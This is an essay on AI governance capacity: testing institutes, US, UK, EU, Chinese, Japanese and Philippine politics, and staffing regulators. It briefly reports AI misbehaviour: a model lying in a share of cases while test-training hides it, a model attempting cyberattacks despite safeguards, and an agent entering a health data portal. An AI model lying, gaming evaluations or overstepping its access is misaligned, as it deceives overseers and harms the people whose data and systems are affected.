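Singapore and Korea both belong to the ten-member network of institutes, and their two institutes have jointly tested whether AI agents leak private data while doing routine office work. When the members met in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed the network and, according to the UK government, gave it a new focus on the science of measurement and evaluation. The UK government also presented testing as a way to build the public trust that AI adoption needs. The ten governments can agree on how to measure a model far more easily than on how to respond to an alarming result.

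UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in early 2026, lists eight areas of agreement. Much of the list is ordinary good scientific practice, including setting a clear objective, letting others repeat the test, reporting the uncertainty and checking the logs for errors. The list also includes making the main findings understandable to non-specialists and considering different languages, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Thai.

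Members had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm, what to do first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it. Singapore, Canada and France have since written papers on three of these five questions, but each paper gives one institute's view.

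The July guidance is detailed, but it covers only tests that a computer can mark, mainly of what models can do. It leaves out how to interpret results, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, and "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. These omissions include some of the most important questions for a regulator or an alignment researcher. The guidance refers readers elsewhere for tests of AI agents, which the network's members plan to work on next. A new institute could use the document to train its first engineers, but would need other help to decide whether a model is dangerous.

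### Does this work remove the need to choose?

The case for putting testing first is that the same engineer can serve both governance and technical alignment research. Singapore's experience shows that a country can start testing without a frontier developer, a huge market or a law that binds foreign companies.

A test may change nothing if nobody has to act on the result. The EU can demand evaluations by law, but most institutes elsewhere depend on developers to allow tests and respond to the results voluntarily. Developers sometimes do respond, as Anthropic did to the UK institute's findings about Claude Mythos 5. A government can also attach consequences to test results without an AI law, by making a grant or a hospital's contract depend on them.

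Measuring a fault does not repair it either. An evaluator may find that a model lies in a fifth of cases and have no idea how to stop it. Once developers start training on a test, a good score can even hide the problem, as happened with Claude. Repairing the fault still requires better training methods, and a country that funds only evaluation relies on others to invent them.

Evaluation can also take up most of an institute's time, because every new model needs testing and companies set the timetable. Suppose a pre-release test takes three engineers four weeks, or 12 person-weeks. Six engineers working 45 weeks a year provide 270 person-weeks. Twenty tests would use 240 of them, leaving less than one full-time engineer for everything else. A director will be tempted to spend that remaining time on testing too, because testing is urgent and visible while alignment research can easily wait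 another month. Written limits on the number of tests would help, as would sharing test results between institutes.

Verification will probably compete less with alignment research for staff than evaluation does, because few of the electrical engineers and cryptographers it needs would otherwise have studied how to make models honest. A funder should therefore budget for evaluation and verification separately. Evaluators can contribute to alignment if half of each week is reserved for research, but those who spend the whole year working to release deadlines are doing governance work, even if the job looks technical.

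### Certifiers between rival powers

Testing might also give some middle powers influence that they cannot get through their laws. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that governments have to rely on procedures such as audits and certificates because nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its outputs. The US and China cannot credibly verify each other's claims, so a technically capable country with ties to both could certify and translate between them. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India.

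Korea, Singapore and India each have something to offer. Korea is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, so both powers have reason to stay on good terms with it. Singapore has trusted institutions and works with American, Chinese and European partners on particular tasks. India has influence among developing countries, which Tran thinks it used at the 2023 G20 summit to shift discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

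These examples show countries protecting their trade and helping write principles. None shows a country certifying an American model to China's satisfaction, or a Chinese model to America's. Such certification would require secrets that neither side has offered. Tran does not claim that the three governments follow a deliberate strategy or that a central position automatically brings influence.

Rivals can also do some of the testing themselves. The Trump administration's AI plan directs the American centre, CAISI, to evaluate Chinese frontier models, according to NIST. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). It didn't need a neutral country's help because anyone can download the model. A go-between would be more useful for closed models and for checks inside data centres, where one side has to give outsiders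 access.

Both sides would also have to regard the certifier as neutral. Korea's military alliance with the US makes that difficult. India, like China, is not a member of the network of institutes. Singapore has the best claim of the three, but in December 2025 it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led AI coalition. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) explains that the following September it was considering an invitation to join an AI cooperation organisation proposed by China. Being in the US-led coalition may already make China less willing to trust Singapore's certificates, and accepting China's invitation could make the US less willing to trust them too.

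Singapore is nevertheless building the relationships that the role would need. Singapore AI Safety Hub's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* (2026) lists mentors from Oxford and from Tsinghua and Fudan, two leading Chinese universities. At a forum on China in September, the Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How said countries with different rules could agree on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). Days later, at the United Nations, the foreign minister proposed common testing standards and possibly a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026).

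Better verification technology would make a certifier's reputation less important. The taps and hashes in current proposals are meant to let two countries check each other's data centres without trusting the same chips. If they work, the United States and China will not have to trust Singapore's certification. They will still need a site for the secure facility and engineers both sides will admit. A small country could start training those engineers before any treaty exists.

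## How the political system changes what is feasible

Singapore could set up its scheme for accrediting AI testers without a new AI law, because the scheme is voluntary. A government depends much more on its political system if it wants to make testing compulsory or keep an institute going after the next election.

### Five features that matter

The number of bodies that can block a law mainly affects governance work. Suppose that a bill needs the approval of *k* bodies, and that each approves it with probability *a*, independently of the others. The bill passes with probability

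*a*ᵏ.

If each body that must approve a bill has a 70% chance of doing so, independently of the others, a bill that needs two approvals passes about half the time, and one that needs four passes about a quarter of the time. In practice, the decisions are not independent, since one party may control several bodies. A repeal needs the same approvals, so a law that is hard to pass is also hard to undo. A research grant often needs only a line in a budget, which makes it easier both to start and to stop.

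An agency's legal independence determines whether a minister can dismiss its head, change its remit or hold back its reports. A regulator without this protection may hesitate to fine a company whose investment the government wants. A testing institute can lose permission to publish its results even if nobody interferes with the tests.

Governance work can continue after ministers lose interest if people outside government are free to campaign and sue. Technical researchers need less of this freedom, but they need to be free to publish results that embarrass a ministry or a large company.

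The division of powers between levels of government can widen or narrow a government's options for governing AI. An American state can legislate while Congress is deadlocked, whereas an EU member state has little left to enforce once the EU has taken over a subject. Alignment research depends less on this division because several levels of government can usually fund it.

Frequent changes of leader disrupt both governance work and technical research. Britain had five prime ministers between 2019 and 2024, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how these changes interrupted the country's work on AI rules. Technical research is affected too, because a four-year programme can outlast the minister who approved it.

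### The United States: a weak federal centre and a divided Congress

No statute protects the American testing centre, so the Trump administration could change most things about it by instruction. It has renamed the centre twice. The first change, in 2025, shifted the emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The second, in the autumn of 2026, added "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

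The centre also lost two directors within four months. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, held the post for four days in April 2026. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic for Burns's departure. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Stanciuc reports that Fall resigned, but Khanna cites reports that the White House forced him out too. The head of NIST, the centre's parent body, has since also served as the centre's acting director.

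In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* account linking the instruction to fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Trump had just signed an order assigning the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. Some officials thought this duplicated the centre's work.

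Security is a good reason to withhold some details of a test, but it does not easily explain all the missing material. Khanna complains that the centre also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's own AI plan had told it to study. Some Republicans objected to the wider pause. Senator Ted Budd argues in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that open findings help American companies and researchers. Despite the pause, the centre and the UK institute published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

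The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, according to two former officials, the centre had been informally asked to report to a White House office. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought closer contact could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither news report describes a case in which the White House changed a result.

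Congress could give the centre a firmer basis by writing it into law. On 25 June, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would do this and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thought this was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He is also working with a Democrat on a broader draft that would combine the measure with a federal override of many state AI laws. If the measure advances only as part of that package, it will probably face much more opposition.

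A bill that would impose real duties on companies met resistance sooner. On 29 September, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI safety board with enforceable standards and require frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner used unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz thought the bill gave the board too much authority and wanted any federal standards to also address the "patchwork" of state laws.

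The bill can still go through the ordinary process despite Cruz's objection. But that usually takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, a majority in the House and the president's signature, and Trump opposes federal AI legislation. Cruz is also working with senators from both parties on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. Warner said that every member he had talked to thought Congress needed to act, but general agreement achieves little when so many people can block a particular bill.

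On the day of Cruz's objection, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary pact instead. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while other accounts call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking, accept outside assessments, and have a board-level committee review internal progress reports. The White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In November, it still had not said how it would monitor the companies. According to the pact's text, it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so the pact could become a first draft for legislation.

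The president can still act forcefully without Congress. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Few regulators have done as much to a frontier developer. But the administration keeps its voluntary framework for reviewing new models secret, so outsiders cannot tell what would lead it to act this way again. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework.

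For someone choosing a governance job in America, a White House post may offer great influence, but only until the political mood or the president changes. State governments offer a slower route to influence. California and New York have passed laws on the most capable models, but Duball notes that most state efforts concern narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions. The main political risk to state laws is that Congress will override them, though its attempts have failed so far.

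### The United Kingdom: speed without a statute

Britain also built its institute without legislation, which was an advantage at first. Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. The taskforce was originally meant to build up national AI capability and encourage the use of reliable models, but within months ministers had changed its focus to safety and put the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth in charge. It copied the working methods of the government's Covid vaccine taskforce, and Ritchie and colleagues describe its hires from leading AI companies as impressive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute began large-scale tests as soon as the company gave it access to a model.

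Ministers could narrow the institute's remit just as easily. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that they changed it twice in 15 months. When they renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they left bias, discrimination and broader social harms out of its work, and Parliament did not have to vote. A team that had spent a year preparing tests for discrimination would have had no legal grounds to keep the project.

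Rost assesses six AI governance arrangements against standards from political theory and rates the British institute "failing" on its power to correct a dangerous model. The institute cannot make a company disclose information, change a model or delay a release. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, but this one rests on facts about the institute's powers.

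A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass most of what it wants, so a blocked Parliament does not explain the lack of legislation. Labour won a large majority in 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the companies building the most powerful models, but it had not passed such a law by early 2026. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, especially from America. Peter Kyle, who in opposition had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" on AI, called as technology secretary for "a sense of humility" towards companies that outspend the British state on innovation.

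A statute would not have fully protected the institute either. The Competition and Markets Authority has a firm basis in law, yet in January 2025 the government replaced one of its leaders after judging the authority's plans to promote growth inadequate. Support from both parties has so far given the AI institute much of the protection that a statute might have. The institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government. Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak, wrote Labour's AI plan, which backed the institute's testing.

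### The European Union: what remains for member states

EU laws are slow to make because the Commission has to propose them and the European Parliament and national governments both have to agree. The AI Act took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024. Parliament added language on general-purpose systems only in June 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. But repealing the Act would require the same steps, so a change of government in one country would not be enough to undo it.

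The EU AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so a French or Polish official cannot fine OpenAI under those rules. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, and the Commission's political leaders also negotiate trade with Washington. Member states that want firm enforcement have to press for it through the AI Board, where each has a seat, and through diplomacy.

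National authorities still supervise most AI systems that people meet in daily life, such as software that ranks job applicants. They can investigate a system and order a company to withdraw it. If the developer of the underlying model won't supply information that an authority needs to finish an investigation, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain it. Member states also run testing schemes for new products, decide how their own hospitals and ministries buy AI, and keep control of national security, which the Act does not cover.

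Rost reports that 14 of the 27 EU member states had named no national authority under the AI Act by the deadline. Spain created a single AI agency, while Finland divided the task among existing regulators. Technical standards for high-risk systems have also arrived late, and the EU has extended some deadlines to late 2027. Most providers of these systems will check their own compliance, and outside certification will be required mainly for biometric identification. National authorities therefore need people who can tell when a company's self-assessment is wrong.

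A member state with one governance post to fill at home should therefore usually choose somebody who can inspect AI in use. The Act places almost no restrictions on technical research, so a national government can fund work on deceptive models without EU approval, limited mainly by its own budget.

### China: state direction and little independent advocacy

China's regulators can issue rules quickly because no opposition party or independent court is likely to block them. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, published a draft of its measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. A broader law has been harder to produce, and ministries with different aims can slow one even in a one-party state. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the national legislature's plan for 2025 did not schedule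 one.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a company to carry out a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could shape opinion. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered nationally. The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they do little about dangers inside a laboratory.

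A national standards committee, TC260, turns these rules into tests. Under its 2024 requirements, companies had to keep at least 2,000 test questions and check that at least 90% of sampled answers were acceptable. The requirements list 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and much of the testing is political censorship. The second version of the committee's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, also covers loss of human control and help with biological or chemical weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds state support for AI research and for monitoring its risks.

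State-backed laboratories do much of China's technical work on AI safety. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, which began work in February 2025, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks with no power to regulate. Concordia AI's 2025 review found that Chinese output of technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in about a year. The exact figure depends on which papers count as safety research, but the growth shows that close state control has not prevented it.

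Independent advocacy is much more restricted in China. A Chinese non-profit generally needs a government sponsor before it can register. A foreign one has to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor. An organisation that can lose its sponsor will hesitate to campaign for a halt to AI development or accuse a ministry of hiding a test result, as American groups routinely do.

Experts can still influence policy from inside the system. Two groups of Chinese legal scholars published their own drafts of an AI law, in 2023 and 2024. Regulators softened the generative AI measures after consultation. The draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final text asked companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy. A Chinese engineer on a standards committee may affect every registered service, though only on subjects that the state wants to discuss.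 On those subjects, the engineer may have more influence than most Western policy researchers can hope for.

### Japan: a law that relies on guidance

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. The governing coalition had lost its majority in the lower house, so it needed opposition votes. The act imposes no fines, which probably made it easier to agree on than a law like the EU's AI Act.

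The Act created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the rest of the cabinet, and required a national AI plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025, two months after a new prime minister took office, so the work survived at least one change of leader. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and respond with advice or guidance.

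Officials in such a system have to persuade. In October 2025, Japanese ministers asked OpenAI to stop its video generator Sora 2 from imitating anime characters. OpenAI had already promised copyright owners more control, so the effect of the request is hard to judge. A company that depends on good relations with Japanese ministries has reason to comply with such requests, but a foreign developer can ignore them without legal penalty unless an older law, such as the copyright act, applies.

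A Japanese ministry needs engineers more than litigators because the Act contains little to enforce. An engineer who can show a company exactly where its model fails makes the government's advice harder to dismiss. Officials can also revise guidance without returning to parliament, which suits a technology that changes every few months.

### Is technical work the safer choice?

People who expect little from their government often conclude they should do technical research instead. A university group can test a training method this year, whatever Congress does about Senator Warner's bill. In China, a researcher can study how models deceive people without criticising a ministry.

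Some rough arithmetic supports them. Suppose a measure takes effect with probability *q*, and the government has a probability *h* of ending it after each year. Over ten years, the expected number of years in operation is

*q* × [1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰] / *h*.

Over ten years, a research programme that is certain to start but has a 25% yearly risk of cancellation would run for an average of 3.8 years. A law with a 20% chance of passing and a 5% yearly risk of repeal would be in force for an average of 1.6 years, and would need a 47% chance of passing to match the research. These probabilities are invented, and a year of a good law might reduce risk far more than a year of research, but the example shows that a law's durability alone may not make up for poor odds of passing it.

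The formula also counts a programme as running when the government has stopped it from publishing. On this point, the American record fits the claim poorly. Hostile politics did more visible damage to the federal technical body, which lost its directors and its public reports, than to California's SB 53, which needed years of political bargaining but stayed in force throughout.

Governments can also steer research by moving money. In *Lofgren, Whitesides Demand Transparency on OSTP Initiative Funded with NSF Money* (Office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, 2026), two Democrats accuse the White House science office of diverting funds to its own priorities from the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American university research. The accusation comes from political opponents, but the Foundation's researchers would have little protection if it were true. In Britain, ministers removed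 whole subjects from the institute's remit without changing its budget. A Chinese laboratory may have generous funding for work on loss of control and none for a study of how censorship affects a model's honesty.

Governance work is vulnerable too, because a government can cut an agency's staff even when a statute protects its powers. America's Food and Drug Administration has some of the strongest legal powers in Rost's comparison, including the power to recall medical devices that use AI, but it lost about 15% of its workforce.

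Having more than one source of support protects either kind of work. Inspect, the British institute's testing software, is open source, so other institutes could go on using it if ministers closed the British one. Rost considers this only partial protection, because software cannot act on test results. Joint publication may also help. The assessment of Kimi K3 appeared during the American pause, perhaps because a foreign government had shared the work, though the two institutes have not explained the exception. Legislation can also protect researchers. The House science committee voted 29–0 to put into law a national programme that gives academics access to computing power and data for AI research.

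Policy specialists can prepare for a change in politics. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests that until then they make better arguments to officials and the public, find measures that also serve a government's other goals, such as national security, and draft rules for when interest returns. The events of 2026 partly support this advice. The July break-in at Hugging Face pushed AI safety up the agenda within weeks, and anyone who already had a workable bill had a chance to use it. But Congress had still passed nothing three months later, so having a bill ready saves only drafting time.

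The claim is strongest for an independent researcher in a closed system, who cannot campaign freely but can publish on approved subjects. It is weaker for an insider in that system, who may be able to change a national standard. It is also weaker in an open but hostile system, where a policy specialist can move from the federal government to a state government, a court case or a campaign, while an engineer whose only employer is the government has fewer options. A funder who chooses technical work because it is politically safer should therefore look for groups that own their results and have non-government funding, and should ask who could stop them from publishing.

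## Building and staffing the governance side

Once a government knows what its political system will allow, it can build a team. The order of the steps matters because a government that passes a law before it has any engineers may create duties that nobody can check, and any investigators it hires before it has powers are paid to wait. The times below are rough estimates for a mid-sized country.

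| Step | People needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the powers to ask for | A lawyer, an engineer and an official who knows the existing regulators | 2–3 months |
| Find a minister or legislator who can grant them | One person with political experience, and a legislative drafter | About 3 months for a ministerial order, 1–4 years for a statute |
| Recruit the first team | The head, an operations specialist and an engineer to interview technical candidates | 6–12 months |
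| Write the rules and guidance | The drafter, another lawyer, a standards specialist and two engineers | 6–18 months |
| Enforce | An investigator, a lawyer, an engineer and an operations specialist for each large case | Weeks for a first request for information, 1–3 years for a contested case |

### From powers to enforcement

A practical way to choose powers is to start with an incident and work backwards. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public healthcare system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The team lists the powers that would have helped officials respond and writes down who would use each one, what evidence they would need and how quickly they would have to act. It then checks whether existing law already provides each power. A privacy regulator can often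 demand records, so the government may need to ask the legislature for fewer new powers than it expected.

Whom a governance team should approach depends on which powers are still missing. A minister can usually change the terms on which hospitals buy AI, and a regulator can publish guidance on how an existing law applies. New fines, or a new requirement that companies hand over test results, generally need legislation. A team that wants both ministerial measures and legislation should ask for the ministerial measures first, because it can learn from them while the bill is in committee.

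Recruitment and drafting overlap in practice. At least one engineer should start before the drafter finishes, since a draft is far easier to change than a statute. The whole sequence took the European Union more than five years, from the Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 to its first formal requests to model developers in August 2026. A country that only wants to change its procurement terms could finish within a year.

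### The people to look for

A legislative drafter turns a minister's aim into clauses that a court can apply. Most countries employ these lawyers in a justice ministry or a parliamentary office, and borrowing one is usually quicker than hiring one. A technical adviser tells the drafter what can be measured, and later checks companies' test results for omissions. Universities, cybersecurity agencies and the safety teams of AI companies are the obvious places to find an adviser.

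A standards specialist turns a general duty, such as testing for dangerous abilities, into a procedure with a pass mark. People who have done this for medical devices or aircraft parts can learn the AI side on the job. Investigators, who have to gather evidence that will survive an appeal, are easiest to find in competition, data-protection and product-safety authorities. Experience of arms control or trade talks is probably more useful to the diplomat than a technical degree, as long as the diplomat can readily consult an engineer.

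The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants, lists the requirements for some of these posts. Legal officers need at least two years' experience of EU digital, competition or product-safety law if they have a master's degree, or three years if they have a bachelor's. That experience must include hands-on compliance checks, audits or investigations, either inside an authority or while advising companies. Technology specialists can come from ten backgrounds, including model testing, computer hardware, security and forecasting. They will work with lawyers in teams that investigate possible breaches.

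The Commission also wants operations specialists to sort incoming messages, track each company's replies and flag missed deadlines, and it wants paralegals to manage the case files. New regulators can easily overlook these posts, and their lawyers then spend much of the week chasing documents.

### The EU AI Office

In early 2024 the Commission planned an AI Office of about 100 people, 80 recruited from elsewhere and 20 transferred from its own departments. According to Euronews (2024), it did not expect extra money from the EU's long-term budget, which runs until 2027. The office has since outgrown that plan. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff, which is true but out of date. In a parliamentary reply in 2026, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, put the figure at more than 140 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's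 AI Office*). A Commission official told Soares that it was 145 by July.

Only about half of these people enforce the AI Act. In July, 72 people worked in the two units that do so, 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The other units deal with matters such as research, innovation and the use of AI in healthcare. Virkkunen said the safety unit had more than 40 people, while *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 in late July. The unit may have lost a few people, or the counts may treat temporary staff differently. Even the higher figure is small for the job. More than 30 developers received a request for information in August, so the compliance unit had about one person for each developer, and it had other work to do as well.

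The Commission wants to expand the AI Office, but the planned number of new staff has changed. In November 2025 the office planned to hire another 53 people, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By July 2026 the Commission had proposed 38. The call for applicants, which closed on 8 September, estimates about 40 contract posts over 2027 and probably describes the same expansion. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, although *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) treats the new staff as settled.

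If 40 people arrive and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 112 staff. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in European Business Review that they should have more than 200 by the end of 2025.

The new contracts last one year at first and six years at most. *Remuneration* (2025), from the EU agency Fusion for Energy, puts basic pay for graduate-level contract staff at €4,449 a month in the lowest grade. According to the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025), someone with five years' experience enters that agency one grade higher, which pays €5,034 on the Fusion for Energy scale, and someone with 17 years enters at €6,445. If the Commission uses the same bands, an engineer with ten years' experience would earn about €60,000 a year before allowances.

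Temporary administrators earn more. A European Commission (2025) vacancy in the regulation unit covered grades with starting salaries from €6,153 to €14,604 a month. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* points out that EU staff pay little tax and that these salaries would be good in most sectors, but that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

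The European Commission's AI Office filled its senior policy posts much faster than its technical ones. In June 2024, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* reported that only the posts of AI safety unit head and chief scientific adviser were vacant. In December 2025, the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, to head the safety unit, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

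The adviser's post took even longer to fill. Applications closed on 13 December 2024, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) estimated the pay at €13,500–15,000 a month. A year later the post was still empty. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published in August, names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the adviser.

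While those posts were vacant, the office was overseeing a code of practice for the most capable models, and it missed the 2 May 2025 deadline for publishing the code, according to Euronews (2025). The office had to settle highly technical questions without its two most senior technical people, though the vacancies may not have caused the delay.

The AI Office had recruitment problems besides pay. Transformer found that hiring took several months and that some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits must be EU citizens, and the office was under informal pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and at least two members of the AI Office moved there in 2025. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* reports that within three months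 of its founding, the British institute had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies.

The AI Office did better at hiring below the top level. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted people from Google, the University of Oxford and the British institute. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. Since June 2026 the office has also been able to consult a panel of 60 independent experts appointed for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). These experts can help with difficult questions, but they cannot replace employees who follow a company's conduct from week to week.

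### Fellowships

A government that cannot match private salaries can still bring in specialists through placement fellowships, in which a foundation or public fund pays a specialist to work in a ministry or a legislator's office, often for a year. On the EU pay scale, a mid-career technical adviser would cost about €139,000 a year, including 30% for pension contributions and allowances. The office gets help without creating a permanent post, and the specialist learns how officials make decisions. But a one-year fellow may leave just after learning the job, so a placement works best when the office has a permanent post to offer afterwards.

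The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, has fellows who develop proposals for the US government without taking a government job. More than 3,700 people applied to its Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship in 2026. Their ideas came from many disciplines, so some applicants may not have wanted to work on AI. The autumn AI safety fellows are working on subjects such as how agencies should evaluate models before using them, how to protect against biological threats, and how to train a safety workforce.

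One of their memos shows what such a fellow can produce. It concerns the presidential order that set up a classified test of models' hacking ability. Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold for a dangerous model and decides which models cross it. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing, because their contracts keep them from depending on AI developers' money. The agency head would still make the final decision. The estimated cost is $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

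The memo specifies which power to use, who would be responsible, the procedure and the cost, which is most of what an official needs to start work. Its weak point is the testers' independence. They would be independent of the companies but not of the National Security Agency, whose judgement they would be checking, because the agency is part of the Defense Department, which would pay for the testing.

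The number of applicants suggests that many people want to do policy work, but is not evidence that a fellowship puts people into government. A funder comparing programmes should ask how many places each offers, what a place costs and, most importantly, how many former fellows work in public service two years later, though this last figure takes the longest to collect.

### A small non-profit in the Philippines

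A small non-profit in the Philippines reached the people writing the country's AI law without going through a placement scheme. The House of Representatives' technical working group on a proposed Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act invited Safe AI Philippines to speak at its meeting on 13 July 2026. UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* confirms the date, the bill and the chair, Javier Miguel Benitez. UP CIDS is a University of the Philippines research centre that also took part. The evidence that Safe AI Philippines was invited comes from people in the region's AI safety community.

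Safe AI Philippines proposed a new AI Resilience Institute to handle technical audits and standards, and wanted the planned Philippine AI Commission to focus on diplomacy. It also wanted the law to protect whistleblowers at companies that use AI.

These proposals had to suit a chair whose main interest was wider use of AI. Digicast Negros' *Javi unveils roadmap to unblock AI Innovation at SONAI 2026* (2026) reports that in January Benitez presented a 24-month plan to make the country "AI-powered". The plan attributed stalled projects to problems such as poor data, slow procurement and uncertain regulation. A safety group could help Benitez with the plan by offering clear standards, which would reduce the regulatory uncertainty.

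Local training has also put at least one person inside the legislature. Yanro Ferrer took the first AI governance course run by AI Safety Diliman, a closely linked group, and worked as a legislative researcher in the House, where Ferrer helped add the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" to a measure on safety standards. This was reportedly the phrase's first appearance in the congressional record. The group uses the Philippines to study how countries that mostly buy AI can write enforceable safeguards, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026).

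In the opinion article *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, Ferrer argues against waiting for the new law. In the meantime, an executive order could get existing agencies to assess the risks of AI in their own fields and keep registers of its use. A central authority could take these over later. The agencies would have to share expertise from the start. The labour department, for example, could not supervise software that manages workers without technical help from the communications department.

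The Philippine approach is cheap because the legislature provides the forum, and a group needs only a few people who can read a bill closely and suggest better wording. But it depends on a committee that listens to outsiders, and it gives no group much control. University researchers had addressed the House committee in March and presented their own brief in July, so Safe AI Philippines was one of several advisers, all of whom lawmakers could ignore.

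### How governance teams fail

Some rules that sound strict, such as a ban on all deception by models, would be impossible to test. A duty to run a named honesty test on every new version, publish the result and explain any decline sounds weaker but is much easier to enforce. A rule is not ready until its drafters can tell an engineer which test result would count as a breach.

The EU's late standards for high-risk systems created a version of this problem. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, has postponed key duties. A government can avoid some of this by having its engineers test a draft rule on an open-weight model before publishing it.

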